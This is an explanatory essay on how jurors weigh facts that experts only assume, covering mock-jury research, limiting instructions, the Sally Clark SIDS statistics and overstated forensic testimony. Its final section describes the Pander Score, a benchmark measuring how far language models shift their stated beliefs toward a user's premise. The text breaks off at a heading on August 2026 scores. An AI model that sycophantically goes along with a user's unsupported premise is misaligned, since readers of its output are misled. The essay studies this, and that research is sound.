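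Careful wording only makes clear what the expert has claimed. Guiteau's witness did not vouch for any of the facts he was asked to assume, but the jurors may have believed them anyway.

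## How jurors treat facts an expert only assumes

Courts that let an expert rely on unproved facts expect jurors to remember that those facts are unproved. Psychologists have tested this on mock jurors, volunteers who read, hear or watch a trial and then give a verdict. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that jurors give these facts less weight but don't disregard them completely.

### Hearsay from an expert in a murder trial

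Schuller (1995), in *Expert Evidence and Hearsay*, came closest to directly testing how jurors treat facts an expert only assumes. She recruited 60 women and 40 men from undergraduate psychology classes to act as jurors in the trial of a woman who was accused of murdering her abusive husband and claimed self-defence.

In all four versions of the trial, the defence called an expert on battered woman syndrome. Schuller (2003) explains in *Expert Evidence and Its Impact on Jurors’ Decisions in Homicide Trials* that such an expert typically describes a repeating cycle of tension, violence and remorse, and says that a woman caught in it may come to feel she can do little to change it. The testimony helps explain why she didn't just leave, the question jurors ask most often.

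The expert also passed on second-hand information from a background investigation. According to *Experts, Judges, and Commentators* (Carlson, 1996), the judge told the jurors not to accept it as true unless other evidence established it. In one version, the court admitted the same information independently of the expert.

Jurors who got the information only from the expert thought the events less likely to have happened than jurors in that version did. But the hearsay still influenced their verdicts, mainly by changing how likely they thought the events were rather than their view of the expert's testimony.

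Under a limiting instruction, jurors are supposed to do the reverse of this. If the expert mentions that a neighbour once heard the husband threaten to kill his wife, jurors should use this only to evaluate the expert's opinion, but Schuller's jurors seem to have used such information more to decide what had happened. In the surveyors' example, raising a juror's confidence in the assumed facts from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise the juror's estimate of the chance that the ship was seaworthy from 0.55 to 0.69, without any new proof.

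The jurors' behaviour is easier to excuse because the hearsay came from a defence witness. The prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror who thinks the husband may well have made the threat has some reason to acquit, even without accepting that he made it. It would be more worrying if jurors half-believed an unproved fact that helped the prosecution.

Carlson argues that jurors should not hear an expert's inadmissible sources even to illustrate the expert's reasoning, and he cites Schuller's experiment as evidence that judges' instructions fail. The jurors did use the hearsay despite the judge's warning, but they believed it less than they would have believed independent evidence. The warning may have partly worked, or the jurors may have discounted second-hand information on their own.

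Testing whether the judge's warning works requires a group of jurors who hear the hearsay without the warning, and Carlson mentions no such group. Suppose jurors rate the chance that the threat was made at 80 out of 100 when the neighbour testifies, and at 50 when they hear of it only from the expert and the judge warns them. If they would have said 50 without the warning, the warning had no effect. If they would have said 75 without it, and jurors who had never heard of the threat would have said 40, the warning removed most of the hearsay's effect.

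Carlson also quotes Schuller's statement that limiting instructions "may even backfire and enhance the impact of the hearsay information". Schuller appears to be summarizing earlier studies there, not reporting her own result. Her experiment averaged only 25 jurors per version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Earlier experiments found that hearsay from ordinary witnesses had very little influence on mock jurors. Schuller suggested that an expert's prestige might make the same kind of information more convincing. That is plausible, but all four versions of her trial used an expert, so the comparison with ordinary witnesses depends on experiments that used different trials.

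### Scenarios that match the case

Schuller's expert repeated information from other people rather than answering a hypothetical question. In two other sets of experiments, the expert came closer to answering one by summarising general research and then applying it to an imaginary case resembling the one on trial.

Brekke and Borgida published the earlier experiments in 1988, using an audiotaped rape trial based on a real case. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making* (Hudspith, Wager and colleagues, 2024), a review of eleven mock-jury studies, summarises the results. The first experiment had 208 students. Some heard an expert explain that false allegations are rare, that most rapists know their victims and that women may not resist because they fear more violence. Others heard the same testimony plus a discussion of a hypothetical scenario, and a control group heard no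 expert.

The students who heard the scenario were more likely to convict than those who heard only the general testimony. They also gave harsher sentences and were less likely to think the complainant had consented. An analysis of the deliberations found that when the expert presented the scenario early in the trial, juries spent less than 2% of their discussion on whether the complainant had resisted, while that topic dominated discussion in the other groups.

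A second experiment, with 144 students, makes the scenario's effect harder to interpret. The scenario again produced more guilty verdicts than the general testimony, but Hudspith and colleagues report that a version they called a "concrete control" did too. Concrete detail may have mattered as much as the scenario's match to the case.

More convictions could mean that the students better understood how the research applied, or that they took the scenario as the expert's opinion that this particular complainant was telling the truth. In 1997, Kovera, Gresham and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Does expert psychological testimony inform or influence juror decision making?*, using a videotaped child sexual abuse trial. The child was calm and confident in some versions and emotional and confused in others. If an expert informs jurors, they should pay more attention to whether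 a child behaves in ways associated with abuse, whereas jurors who are merely persuaded should believe the child more however she behaves.

The expert gave some jurors a summary of the research and others the same summary plus a second one. A third group heard the summary and then a hypothetical scenario linking the research to the facts of the case, which the researchers called concrete testimony. The remaining jurors heard no expert.

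Repeating the research to jurors bolstered the child's testimony, but summarising it once did not, with or without the scenario. The scenario made jurors more sensitive to behaviour associated with abuse, while the research summaries alone made them less sensitive to it. In this trial, the scenario seems to have informed jurors more than it persuaded them.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera later listed both sets of experiments as showing that jurors were more likely to believe a claim of abuse after an expert told them that victims often delay reporting it. That may be true of the testimony about delay, but her summary leaves out the differences between the kinds of testimony, which are the most useful part of the 1997 experiment for anyone interested in hypothetical questions.

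Neither set of experiments shows whether jurors mistake assumed facts for proved ones. The scenarios resembled the evidence, so jurors who believed the facts in a scenario could have learned them from the witnesses. Researchers could test this better by adding a fact that no witness mentions, such as a threat, to the scenario and later asking the jurors whether it had happened.

Lord Ellenborough relied on cross-examination to counter the danger. In another experiment in the review, with 219 students, juries that heard an expert explain common misconceptions about rape were more likely to reach a unanimous guilty verdict than juries that did not. They were less likely to do so if the defence cross-examined the expert. Cross-examination had less effect on what individual jurors believed, and those who heard both the expert and the cross-examination still believed the complainant more than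 those who heard no expert.

### Whether instructions work

A judge can give jurors a limiting instruction or tell them to disregard something altogether. Many lawyers doubt that either works. *Effectiveness of Limiting Instructions*, a section of an evidence treatise, quotes Justice Robert Jackson's remark that all practising lawyers know the assumption that such instructions work is "unmitigated fiction".

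The largest body of evidence concerns judges' instructions to disregard inadmissible evidence. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. But jurors may comply more if the judge gives them a reason.

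People have drawn different conclusions from the meta-analysis. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025), a teaching paper, cites it as showing that general limiting instructions are inadequate. The law professor David Sklansky, in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, a 2013 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, uses it to argue that instructions work imperfectly, pointing out that the effect remaining after an instruction was small on average. The two readings are compatible, because an instruction can remove most of an effect and still leave some behind. A small remaining effect may be tolerable in some cases, but it could change the verdict in a close one.

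Sklansky also reviewed 33 published experiments and found flaws that tend to make jury instructions look less effective than they are. Some experiments compared jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who never heard the evidence. He likens this to testing a drug by comparing sick people who took it with people who were never ill, which shows whether the drug is a perfect cure but not whether it helps.

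Some of the instructions were also very weak. In one experiment, the judge told mock jurors in a bank robbery case to use the defendant's earlier conviction only to help them identify the robber. A juror could obey that instruction and still reason that a man with a record probably did it.

Later writers have also misreported results that favour instructions. Researchers at the London School of Economics found in 1973 that an instruction completely removed the effect of an earlier conviction in both a rape case and a theft case. According to Sklansky, other authors have written that the instruction had a slight effect, an effect in only one of the cases, or no effect.

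His criticisms are persuasive, but the experiments he lists are less encouraging about limiting instructions than about instructions to disregard evidence. In seven of the 33 experiments, jurors were told to use a past conviction or similar evidence for only one purpose, usually to judge whether a witness was believable. All seven reported that the instruction failed, and in one it backfired. At least three of the seven had the missing-control problem, and another was the bank robbery experiment, so they don't prove that such instructions are useless. But they give little reason to expect jurors to use an expert's unproved facts only to evaluate the expert's opinion.

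When nobody has proved a fact that an expert assumed, the judge can give jurors a good reason to disregard it. In a 1997 experiment, mock jurors ignored a wiretap recording if the judge called it unreliable, but did so less consistently if the judge said the police had obtained it illegally. People seem more willing to set aside information that may be wrong than information they believe but are not supposed to use. A judge who says that nobody has proved the van was doing 50 is telling jurors that the information may be wrong.

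A vague warning can also do harm. In the largest experiment Hudspith and colleagues reviewed, with 1,085 participants, a standard instruction to think carefully about the complainant's evidence made jurors less influenced by how emotional she was, but it also made them believe her less overall. A general warning about experts might similarly make jurors doubt sound opinions along with unsupported ones.

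Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, included the comparison group that many earlier experiments lacked. They gave 624 people a written murder trial. Some read about the defendant's old conviction with an instruction to disregard it, some read about it without the instruction, and others did not read about it. The instruction made no significant difference to the verdicts, which the researchers took as further evidence that such instructions do not protect defendants. But the old conviction made no significant difference either, so there may have been no effect for the instruction to remove.

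They also tested a package of four additions to the instruction. The judge explained why the conviction was inadmissible, and the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for mentioning it. Jurors also promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence and advised future jurors on how to disregard it. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high with the ordinary instruction as with the full package. The package is promising but needs a stronger test, because the difference was only just significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction.

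### Why an assumed fact might start to seem true

These experiments do not establish why jurors give weight to unproved facts. Older work in philosophy and psychology suggests some possible causes.

The philosopher David Lewis described how listeners come to accept facts that a speaker only assumes in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). Someone who says "my sister is picking me up" assumes the listener will accept that the speaker has a sister. A listener who didn't know this normally accepts it, because questioning it would hold up the conversation. Philosophers call this presupposition accommodation.

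A question such as "When the van was doing 50, could the driver have stopped?" works the same way, as did the prosecutor's description of the DNA profile in *Williams*. "Assume that the van was doing 50" does not, because it openly presents the speed as a supposition. Accommodation therefore better explains how jurors come to accept an assumption introduced by careless wording than why they believe a properly framed hypothetical. Judges may find such mistakes hard to correct. Sklansky mentions a 1978 experiment in which a judge warned mock jurors against treating implied information as asserted fact, and the warning had no significant effect.

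Repetition is another possible cause. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students in three sessions, two weeks apart, to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true. The ratings rose for repeated statements, including false ones. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. A lawyer may mention an assumed fact in the opening speech, put it to two experts and return to it in closing, so jurors may hear it many times without any more evidence for it.

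In Kovera's study of repeated testimony, the expert repeated general research, and the jurors then gave more credit to the child. This result does not show that repeating an assumed fact makes jurors believe it.

Explaining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977) gave students a patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as suicide. The students then rated that event as more likely, even when they knew it was hypothetical. Psychologists call this the explanation effect. An expert answering a hypothetical question also explains how one thing would lead to another, but jurors only listen to the explanation, while the students had to come up with their own.

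Some of this may be reasonable. The jurors in the van case know that the van hit the pedestrian. If the engineer shows that a van doing 50 could not have stopped within 130 feet, that speed and distance would explain the collision, which gives the jurors a weak reason to believe them. But an inattentive driver would also explain it, and the engineer's calculation does not help the jurors choose between the explanations.

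Many psychologists and legal scholars favour a broader account called the story model, in which jurors fit the evidence into a story that then affects how they interpret each piece of evidence. In a case like Schuller's, an unproved threat might explain a killing that otherwise looks unprovoked. A juror who has built a story around the threat may find it hard to disregard. Sklansky replies that jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as new evidence arrives, so they may be able to drop a fact as well as add one.

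Schuller's jurors may also have reasoned sensibly from the expert's behaviour. If a psychologist relies on a neighbour's report, she presumably finds it believable, which is some evidence that it is true. This reasoning doesn't work for a hypothetical question, because the lawyer chose the facts and the expert would also have answered if they had been different. Nor does it work for the clinic's AI, which would have done the same calculation with 14% growth as with 40%.

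### What student jurors and written trials cannot show

Schuller's jurors were all psychology students, as are many mock jurors in this research. This may matter less than it seems, because Sklansky reports that comparisons of mock and real jurors have not found major, consistent differences in how they reason. But students may start with different beliefs. Hudspith and colleagues note that more educated people tend to accept fewer myths about rape, so an expert who corrects those myths might affect a student jury differently from an ordinary one.

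Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison because of their verdict. Real jurors might take a judge's warning more seriously, or be more reluctant to ignore a fact that could help convict a dangerous person. An experiment on students cannot show which tendency is stronger.

Most of the experiments Sklansky reviewed also left out deliberation, a serious omission because jurors can correct each other. Researchers studying mock deliberations found that when someone brought up inadmissible evidence, other jurors reminded the group to set it aside. In one experiment, an instruction to disregard evidence changed the verdicts of jurors who deliberated, but not their private beliefs. An experiment that measures only private beliefs would therefore miss some of an instruction's effect.

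A written trial compresses days of testimony into a few pages, so a mock juror may read an assumed fact, the judge's warning and the verdict form within half an hour. In a long trial, a real juror has time to forget that a fact came from a lawyer's question and not from a witness, but the opposing lawyer also has more chances to remind the jury. Short experiments cannot show which effect is larger, and they leave little time for the illusory truth effect to develop.

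Researchers can rarely check these results against real juries, and legal restrictions in England and Wales largely prevent it. Sklansky describes one exception, a study of videotaped deliberations from 50 civil trials in Arizona. The researchers expected to see jurors struggle with limiting instructions, but did not. This is only mildly reassuring, because few of the trials included such instructions, and the instructions rarely concerned anything important.

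Experiments that use written trials may be a better guide to how people read documents than to how juries behave. The clinic's board members would probably each read the memo alone, in a few minutes, much as a mock juror reads a written trial.

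## How expert testimony has misled courts

When an expert answers a hypothetical question, jurors at least hear which facts the expert has assumed. In some trials, though, an expert has given the jury a number that rested on an unstated assumption, or stated a conclusion more strongly than the evidence allowed.

### The 1 in 73 million in Sally Clark's trial

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, Christopher in December 1996 and Harry in January 1998. She was alone with each baby when he suddenly became unwell. The pathologist, Alan Williams, first blamed Christopher's death on a chest infection, but changed his mind after examining Harry. In November 1999 a jury voted 10 to 2 to convict Clark of murdering both boys.

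Sir Roy Meadow, a paediatrician, testified for the prosecution. The prosecutor asked him about a government-funded study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), the sudden death of a baby that remains unexplained after a thorough investigation. The study used three factors to predict the risk: a smoker in the household, no wage earner, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. None applied to the Clarks, and the study estimated the risk for families like theirs at 1 in 8,543.

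The prosecutor then asked about two such deaths in one family. According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), Meadow replied that "you have to multiply" 1 in 8,543 by itself, which gives about 1 in 73 million. He added that, with about 700,000 births a year, this would happen by chance roughly once a century.

The general rule for two deaths is

P(both die of SIDS) = P(first does) × P(second does | first did)

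Meadow used 1 in 8,543 for both terms on the right. That is correct only if the deaths are independent, meaning that the first does not change the probability of the second. But brothers share genes and a home. If something in either made Christopher vulnerable, Harry was probably more vulnerable than the average baby. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that independence "would need to be justified empirically", that nobody in the case had justified it, and that there were strong reasons to expect it to be false.

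Later data allow a rough correction. Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died*, followed 2,384 brothers and sisters of Danish babies who had died of SIDS. Eight of them died of it as well, which was 4.27 times the rate in the general population (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 8.53). After a further adjustment for the mother's age and education, the ratio was 3.5. Older studies put it anywhere from 1.7 to 10.1, according to Patient Care Online's *SIDS Recurrence Overestimated, Researchers Say*, although the researchers it quotes thought the true increase might be slight. Multiplying the second term by some of these ratios gives:

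| How many times likelier a second SIDS death is | Chance of two SIDS deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 1 in 73 million |
| 3.5 | 1 in 21 million |
| 4.27 | 1 in 17 million |
| 10 | 1 in 7 million |

None of these ratios fits the Clarks exactly. The Danish researchers could not adjust for smoking, so part of their ratio may reflect smoking risk, which the 1 in 8,543 figure already excludes. They also note that some deaths recorded as SIDS may have been suffocations, which could inflate the ratio.

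The 1 in 8,543 figure was also uncertain. In *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, prepared for Clark's appeal, Philip Dawid made a rough guess at the numbers behind it and found that the true risk could easily be three times as high. Squaring the higher risk gives about 1 in 9 million. If a second death is also 4.27 times more likely, the figure becomes about 1 in 2 million.

The study's report had warned that its figures did not allow for other factors that might run in families. Lawyers for both sides had that text, but the jury received only the table, and Meadow did not mention the warning.

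The same kind of multiplication could mislead the clinic's board. Suppose two senior nurses each have a 10% chance of leaving next year, and the memo puts the chance of losing both at 1%. If a rival hospital is about to offer higher pay, both may well leave, and the true chance could be several times higher. A board member who sees only the 1% can't tell that it assumes the nurses will decide independently.

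### What a rare event proves

Treating even 1 in 17 million as proof of murder is a separate mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The fallacy is to confuse the chance of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the chance that the defendant is innocent. The Royal Statistical Society noted that some press reports had given 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental. It is rare for a family to lose two babies to SIDS or for a mother to murder two babies. Since both boys had died, the jury needed to know which explanation was likelier.

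Dawid showed the flaw in this reasoning by applying it to murder. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were murdered before their first birthday. Squaring that rate, as Meadow had squared the rate of sudden infant death, gives a probability of about 1 in 2.2 billion that two babies in one family would be murdered. By Meadow's reasoning, that figure would rule out Clark having killed her sons.

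He then set out the proper comparison with invented numbers, in which 30 of 150 million families like the Clarks lose two babies to SIDS and 10 lose two to murder. Before anyone looks at the medical evidence, there is a 75% chance that a family that has lost two babies lost them to SIDS. If the medical signs in the case are five times as likely after murder as after SIDS, the odds change from 3 to 1 in favour of SIDS to 5 to 3 in favour of murder. The probability of murder is then 62.5%, far too low for a criminal conviction.

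Clark's first appeal failed in 2000. The judges accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure was "no help" in deciding whether the deaths were natural, but they thought the rest of the case was overwhelming. They also said "the precise figures are not important", because two SIDS deaths in a family are very unusual by any estimate.

That last argument was wrong, because the precise figure matters a great deal once someone makes the right comparison. Dawid's invented rates were 1 in 5 million for two SIDS deaths and 1 in 15 million for two murders. Keep his rate for murder and set the medical evidence aside. With Meadow's 1 in 73 million for SIDS, the probability that the deaths were SIDS is about 17%. With 1 in 17 million, it is about 47%. (A real calculation would need a better figure for murder too, since a parent who has killed one child is presumably more likely to kill another.)

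The comparison also assumes that SIDS and murder are the only possibilities. At the trial, the doctors largely agreed that Harry's death was not a true SIDS case, so Meadow's figure did not cover the natural causes still possible for him, such as an infection. A second appeal succeeded in 2003, mainly because of laboratory results that suggested an infection and that no lawyer on either side had seen at the trial. The judges said they would probably have allowed the appeal on the statistics alone if the lawyers had argued the point fully.

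### Overstated testimony about blood and hair

Meadow's number came from one case. Several reviews have looked for misleading testimony across many trials, most of them American.

In *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, Garrett and Neufeld (2009) studied people whom DNA testing had cleared after their convictions. (Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people.) They identified 156 whose trials included testimony from prosecution forensic analysts, and obtained transcripts for 137. In 82 of those 137 trials (60%), an analyst gave testimony that misstated the data or had no data to support it. The 82 trials involved 72 analysts from 25 states, so the problem was not limited to a few witnesses.

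Gary Dotson, convicted of rape in Illinois in 1979, was the first person in the United States to be cleared by such testing. The laboratory work at his trial was sound, but the state's analyst gave misleading testimony about it. He testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, as do 11% of white people. He did not tell the jury that the woman was also type B and that the sample contained her fluids. All the type B material could have come from her, in which case the test gave no information about the man. Like Meadow's figure, the 11% depended on an unstated assumption.

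Microscopic hair comparison gave experts more room to overstate the evidence. An examiner compares about 20 features of a hair from the crime scene with those of a sample from the suspect and decides whether the two are consistent. But nobody knows how many other people's hair would also be consistent. After DNA testing cleared three men against whom FBI hair examiners had testified, the FBI and the Justice Department began to review their old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL).

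NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) reports that reviewers had identified nearly 3,000 cases and examined about 500 by March 2015. In 268 of these, an examiner had given trial testimony that linked the defendant to the crime, and in 257 of the 268 (96%), the testimony contained erroneous statements. Of 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or in a laboratory report. At least 35 defendants in the 268 cases had been sentenced to death. A later update found errors in 93% of 484 cases.

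The reviewers looked for three kinds of error. Some examiners said or implied that a hair came from one person and no one else. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) calls this claiming a "match". Others gave a probability that the hair came from a particular person, without data to support it. Others cited the number of hairs they had examined over their careers as if this showed they were right about the one in court.

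Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* that an examiner can exaggerate the strength of a real link. An examiner can also speak carefully about a hair that came from somebody else. A 96% rate of erroneous testimony therefore does not mean that examiners linked the wrong person to the hair 96% of the time.

Cole and colleagues also report that FBI examiners made erroneous statements 86% more often in testimony than in their written reports. They think the most likely reason is pressure at trial to secure a conviction. Another reason may be that examiners can consider each word of a report but have to answer a prosecutor's questions on the spot, often in the prosecutor's terms.

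### What exonerations can show

The broadest of these reviews is John Morgan's *Wrongful convictions and claims of false or misleading forensic evidence* (2023). Morgan, a consultant to the National Institute of Justice, examined 732 wrongful convictions and the 1,391 forensic examinations in those cases. He chose cases that the National Registry of Exonerations had labelled as involving false or misleading forensic evidence. The examinations covered 34 disciplines, according to Criminal Legal News.

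Morgan sorted the problems into five types: misstatements in reports, wrong identifications or classifications, errors in testimony, failures by lawyers and other officers of the court, and mishandled evidence. Most of the errors were not wrong identifications or classifications by forensic scientists. A laboratory that made no such mistakes could therefore still contribute to many wrongful convictions if its analysts misstated their findings in reports or testimony, or if lawyers misused those findings.

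The study can't show how often forensic evidence misleads courts in general, because every case in it already carried the registry's label. Garrett and Neufeld acknowledge a similar limit. Most of their exonerees had been convicted of rape in the 1980s, because those cases left evidence for later DNA testing. Invalid testimony might have been much rarer or much more common in burglary trials.

These studies also do not prove that the testimony caused the convictions. According to a summary from the Office of Justice Programs, earlier research on wrongful convictions could identify "factors" but not causes, because it had no control groups. If analysts also gave invalid testimony in 60% of trials that convicted guilty people, Garrett and Neufeld's 60% would not suggest that invalid testimony makes a wrongful conviction more likely, though such testimony could still have decided some of the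 cases.

Garrett and Neufeld found that defence lawyers rarely cross-examined analysts about the invalid testimony and rarely brought experts of their own. Lawyers therefore often failed to use the main safeguard, but the finding doesn't show how well it works when they do use it, because exonerations also leave out cases in which a lawyer exposed an analyst's mistake and the jury acquitted.

The FBI review is better evidence of how common a problem was, because it started with hair cases rather than exonerations. But it covered only FBI examiners' work from before 2000. When Cole and colleagues applied the review's criteria to exoneration cases with state and local hair experts, they found erroneous testimony in 39%. The comparison is imperfect, because they had complete transcripts for only about 30% of the cases in their study.

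The remaining 61% had used language that the FBI review would have accepted. At Steven Avery's 1985 trial for rape, for example, an analyst testified that a hair from his shirt was "consistent" with the victim's. The analyst conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another, that she could give no probability, and that she could say only that a common source was "not impossible". The jury convicted Avery, who was innocent.

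Cole and colleagues conclude that careful "consistent with" testimony was as damaging as erroneous testimony, and note that it appeared in more of the wrongful convictions. The count alone does not establish that conclusion. If state and local experts usually testified carefully, most wrongful convictions with hair evidence would include careful testimony even if it misled juries less often. In the Avery case, the expert fully stated the limits of her evidence and the jury still convicted an innocent man, but it is unclear whether the hair evidence had much influence on the verdict.

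### Whether anyone corrected the jury

The jury at Clark's trial had most of the usual safeguards against misleading testimony. When her lawyer cross-examined Meadow about the figures, Meadow compared the deaths to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National, a horse race, and winning four years in a row. Races a year apart, with a different horse each time, are close to independent, so his comparison repeated the assumption that the deaths were independent in a form that was easier to remember.

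Professor Berry, a defence expert and one of the four editors of the study Meadow was quoting, told the jury that simply squaring the figure was not legitimate. The judge then warned the jurors that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics". He reminded them of Berry's points and added that one SIDS death in a family does not rule out another.

Nobody knows how the jurors used the number. The Court of Appeal suspected that it may have had "a major effect on their thinking" despite the judge's efforts, and said it would have been wisest to exclude the evidence if the defence had objected. The judge's warning was also vague. The judge told jurors not to convict on statistics, but left out what they most needed to hear, that two murders are rare too.

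Cross-examination could not expose the other hidden assumption in the case. Williams had sent samples from Harry for testing, and the laboratory found *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common bacterium that can kill, in several places, including the fluid around the brain and spine, which is normally sterile. Williams evidently decided that the finding did not matter. He said there was no evidence of acute infection and did not mention the results in any of his statements for the trial. When the jurors asked if there were blood tests for Harry, Williams returned to the witness box and gave answers that were accurate but left out the findings.

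Williams later explained that he referred to additional results only if they were relevant to the cause of death. The judges in 2003 said this amounted to "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it". An expert called by the defence on appeal thought infection was the most likely cause of Harry's death, while the prosecution's experts disagreed. The jury should have heard both views, but no lawyer could ask about the results because only Williams and the laboratory knew they existed.

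Experiments suggest that cross-examination helps jurors see only some flaws in expert evidence, even when the lawyer knows about them. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Margaret Kovera describes several experiments in which researchers planted a defect in the expert's evidence. A well-informed cross-examination helped mock jurors see the problem with a study that lacked a control group. It did not help when a study failed to measure what it was meant to measure, or when an expert relied on an unreliable psychological test.

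A missing control group may be easier to explain to jurors. The cross-examiner can ask what happened to the people who didn't get the treatment, and the jurors can see that the expert has no answer. Meadow's assumption that the two brothers' deaths were independent seems closer to this kind of flaw. If someone had asked him whether a gene that killed one brother might also have killed the other, most jurors would have understood the question.

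In Kovera's account, opposing experts did worse, usually making jurors doubt both experts whether or not the research under attack was sound. That might have helped Clark, but jurors who distrust both experts whenever they disagree would also reject a good calculation. An opposing expert did help jurors tell good research from bad when a visual demonstration showed them the flaws and how these undermined the conclusion. A chart of Dawid's 40 families might have helped Clark's jury more than Berry's objection to squaring.

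The rules for expert witnesses depend on lawyers recognising bad evidence. Kovera and her colleagues gave lawyers a description of research that an expert planned to present, and varied its quality. 95% of the lawyers said they would try to have the evidence excluded, and they were as likely to say so about the best version of the study as about the flawed ones. Judges deciding whether to admit the evidence were no better at telling the versions apart, so Rule 702 may keep out fewer weak opinions than its wording suggests.

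### Rules on what examiners may say

Another remedy is to stop experts from overstating their conclusions. FBI hair examiners had no written standards for testimony until 2012, according to *DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony from unit* (2015), and in 2015 the bureau was planning standards for 19 forensic disciplines. The Justice Department has since issued rules called Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports, with a separate document for each discipline.

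The 2020 version for fingerprints prohibits all three errors from the hair review. Examiners may not say that two prints came from the same source to the exclusion of all others. They may not give a numerical probability without relevant data, or cite the number of comparisons they have made as a direct measure of their accuracy in the current comparison. They also may not claim that their method has a zero error rate.

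Examiners may still tell a jury that, in their opinion, two prints came from the same source. Examiners know how this differs from the forbidden claim to have excluded everyone else, but jurors may not notice the difference. The rules also apply only to the department's own examiners. State or local analysts handled 106 of the 125 exoneration cases that Cole and colleagues analysed.

Rules for examiners cannot control how lawyers present an examiner's testimony. In the Central Park jogger case, New York prosecuted a group of teenagers for an attack on a woman. A hair expert testified that hairs found on one of the teenagers "could have" come from her, but the prosecutor told the jury in her closing speech that a hair from his underpants "matched" the woman's. Courts later threw out the convictions, and an FBI specialist said the hairs had not been suitable for comparison.

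## How language models treat assumptions inside instructions

A lawyer can ask an expert whether she is assuming a fact or vouching for it, but a board member reading an AI's memo has only the memo to go on. Researchers have begun to measure how much support for a premise a reader would find in such a text.

### How the Pander Score works

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model switched answers. Botas and colleagues point out that people often defer only partly, like an employee who knows a deal is dead but tells an optimistic boss that "there is still hope". Their Pander Score is meant to measure these partial shifts.

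The researchers began with 349 statements in seven areas, including nutrition, history, party politics and the paranormal. Two language models wrote about 32 prompts for each statement, 11,172 in all, as users who believed it, doubted it or had no view. About 6,900 of the prompts were conversational, meaning the user wants an answer, and about 4,200 were instructional, meaning the user assigns a task, such as writing a memo or an op-ed. The researchers gave the prompts to 18 models from eight developers.

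Two judge models then estimated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each prompt's writer seemed to believe the statement and how strongly each response supported it. A response scores 0.8 if its writer would pay 80 cents for the imaginary dollar ticket. The researchers averaged the two judges' estimates, or discarded the item if the estimates differed by more than 0.2.

A user can get a high estimate without explicitly stating a belief. The judges' instructions give "Obviously the earth is flat -- now, given that, calculate the distance from..." as an example of a 0.99. The clinic manager's "demand will rise 40%" would probably score nearly as high, even if she privately doubts it. The judges also consider what a response leaves out, such as a caveat that a more doubtful writer would have added, so a memo that builds on a premise without questioning it can count as supporting it.

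Two screens remove prompts that would make the test unfair. One drops any prompt that contains substantial new evidence, because a model that changes its answer in response to evidence isn't being sycophantic. The other keeps a prompt only if two more judge models both rate it at least 90% certain that the truth of the statement matters to the task. They assess whether the user would be disappointed to learn that the model had thought the premise wrong and silently gone along with it, and whether going along with a wrong premise would clearly harm the user or somebody else.

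The request for debating points on school uniforms would fail this screen, because the exercise works just as well if uniforms are a bad idea. The doctor's discharge report would pass, because a mistake could hurt the patient. Roughly 1,900 instructional prompts passed, so it is hard to dismiss the results as models helping with harmless exercises.

For each model and each statement, the researchers then fitted a line:

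logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

Here v is the belief expressed in the prompt and c is the belief expressed in the response. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability x is ln(x / (1 − x)). It is zero when x is 0.5, so α gives the model's position when the user seems neutral. The slope β measures how far the response moves when the user's apparent belief moves. The Pander Score is the average slope across statements, weighted by the number of prompts for each statement and multiplied by 100. A model scores 0 if its responses don't change with the user's opinion, and 100 if they move exactly as far as the user's opinion does.

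Log-odds give more weight to changes near certainty. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 is about eight times as large a move as going from 0.50 to 0.55, even though the first is four percentage points and the second is five. This seems sensible, since someone who goes from 95% to 99% sure has cut the chance of being wrong from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100.

### From unsure to confident

Suppose a user's apparent belief in a claim rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, so the log-odds rise from 0 to about 2.20. A model with a score of 19 shifts its log-odds by 19% of that amount, or 0.42. If its response to the neutral user expressed a belief of 0.5, its response to the confident user expresses about 0.60. With the same starting point, a model with a score of 70 shifts by 1.54 and reaches about 0.82.

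The difference is larger when the model would otherwise doubt the claim. Suppose the model expresses a belief of 0.1 to a neutral user, and another user writes as if the claim were settled, at 0.99. With a score of 19, the model's expressed belief rises to about 0.21, and a reader would still see that the claim is doubtful. With a score of 70, it rises to about 0.73, and a reader would think the claim is probably true. This example uses average scores, and a real model's expressed belief will shift little on some claims and a lot on others.

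### Scores in August 2026

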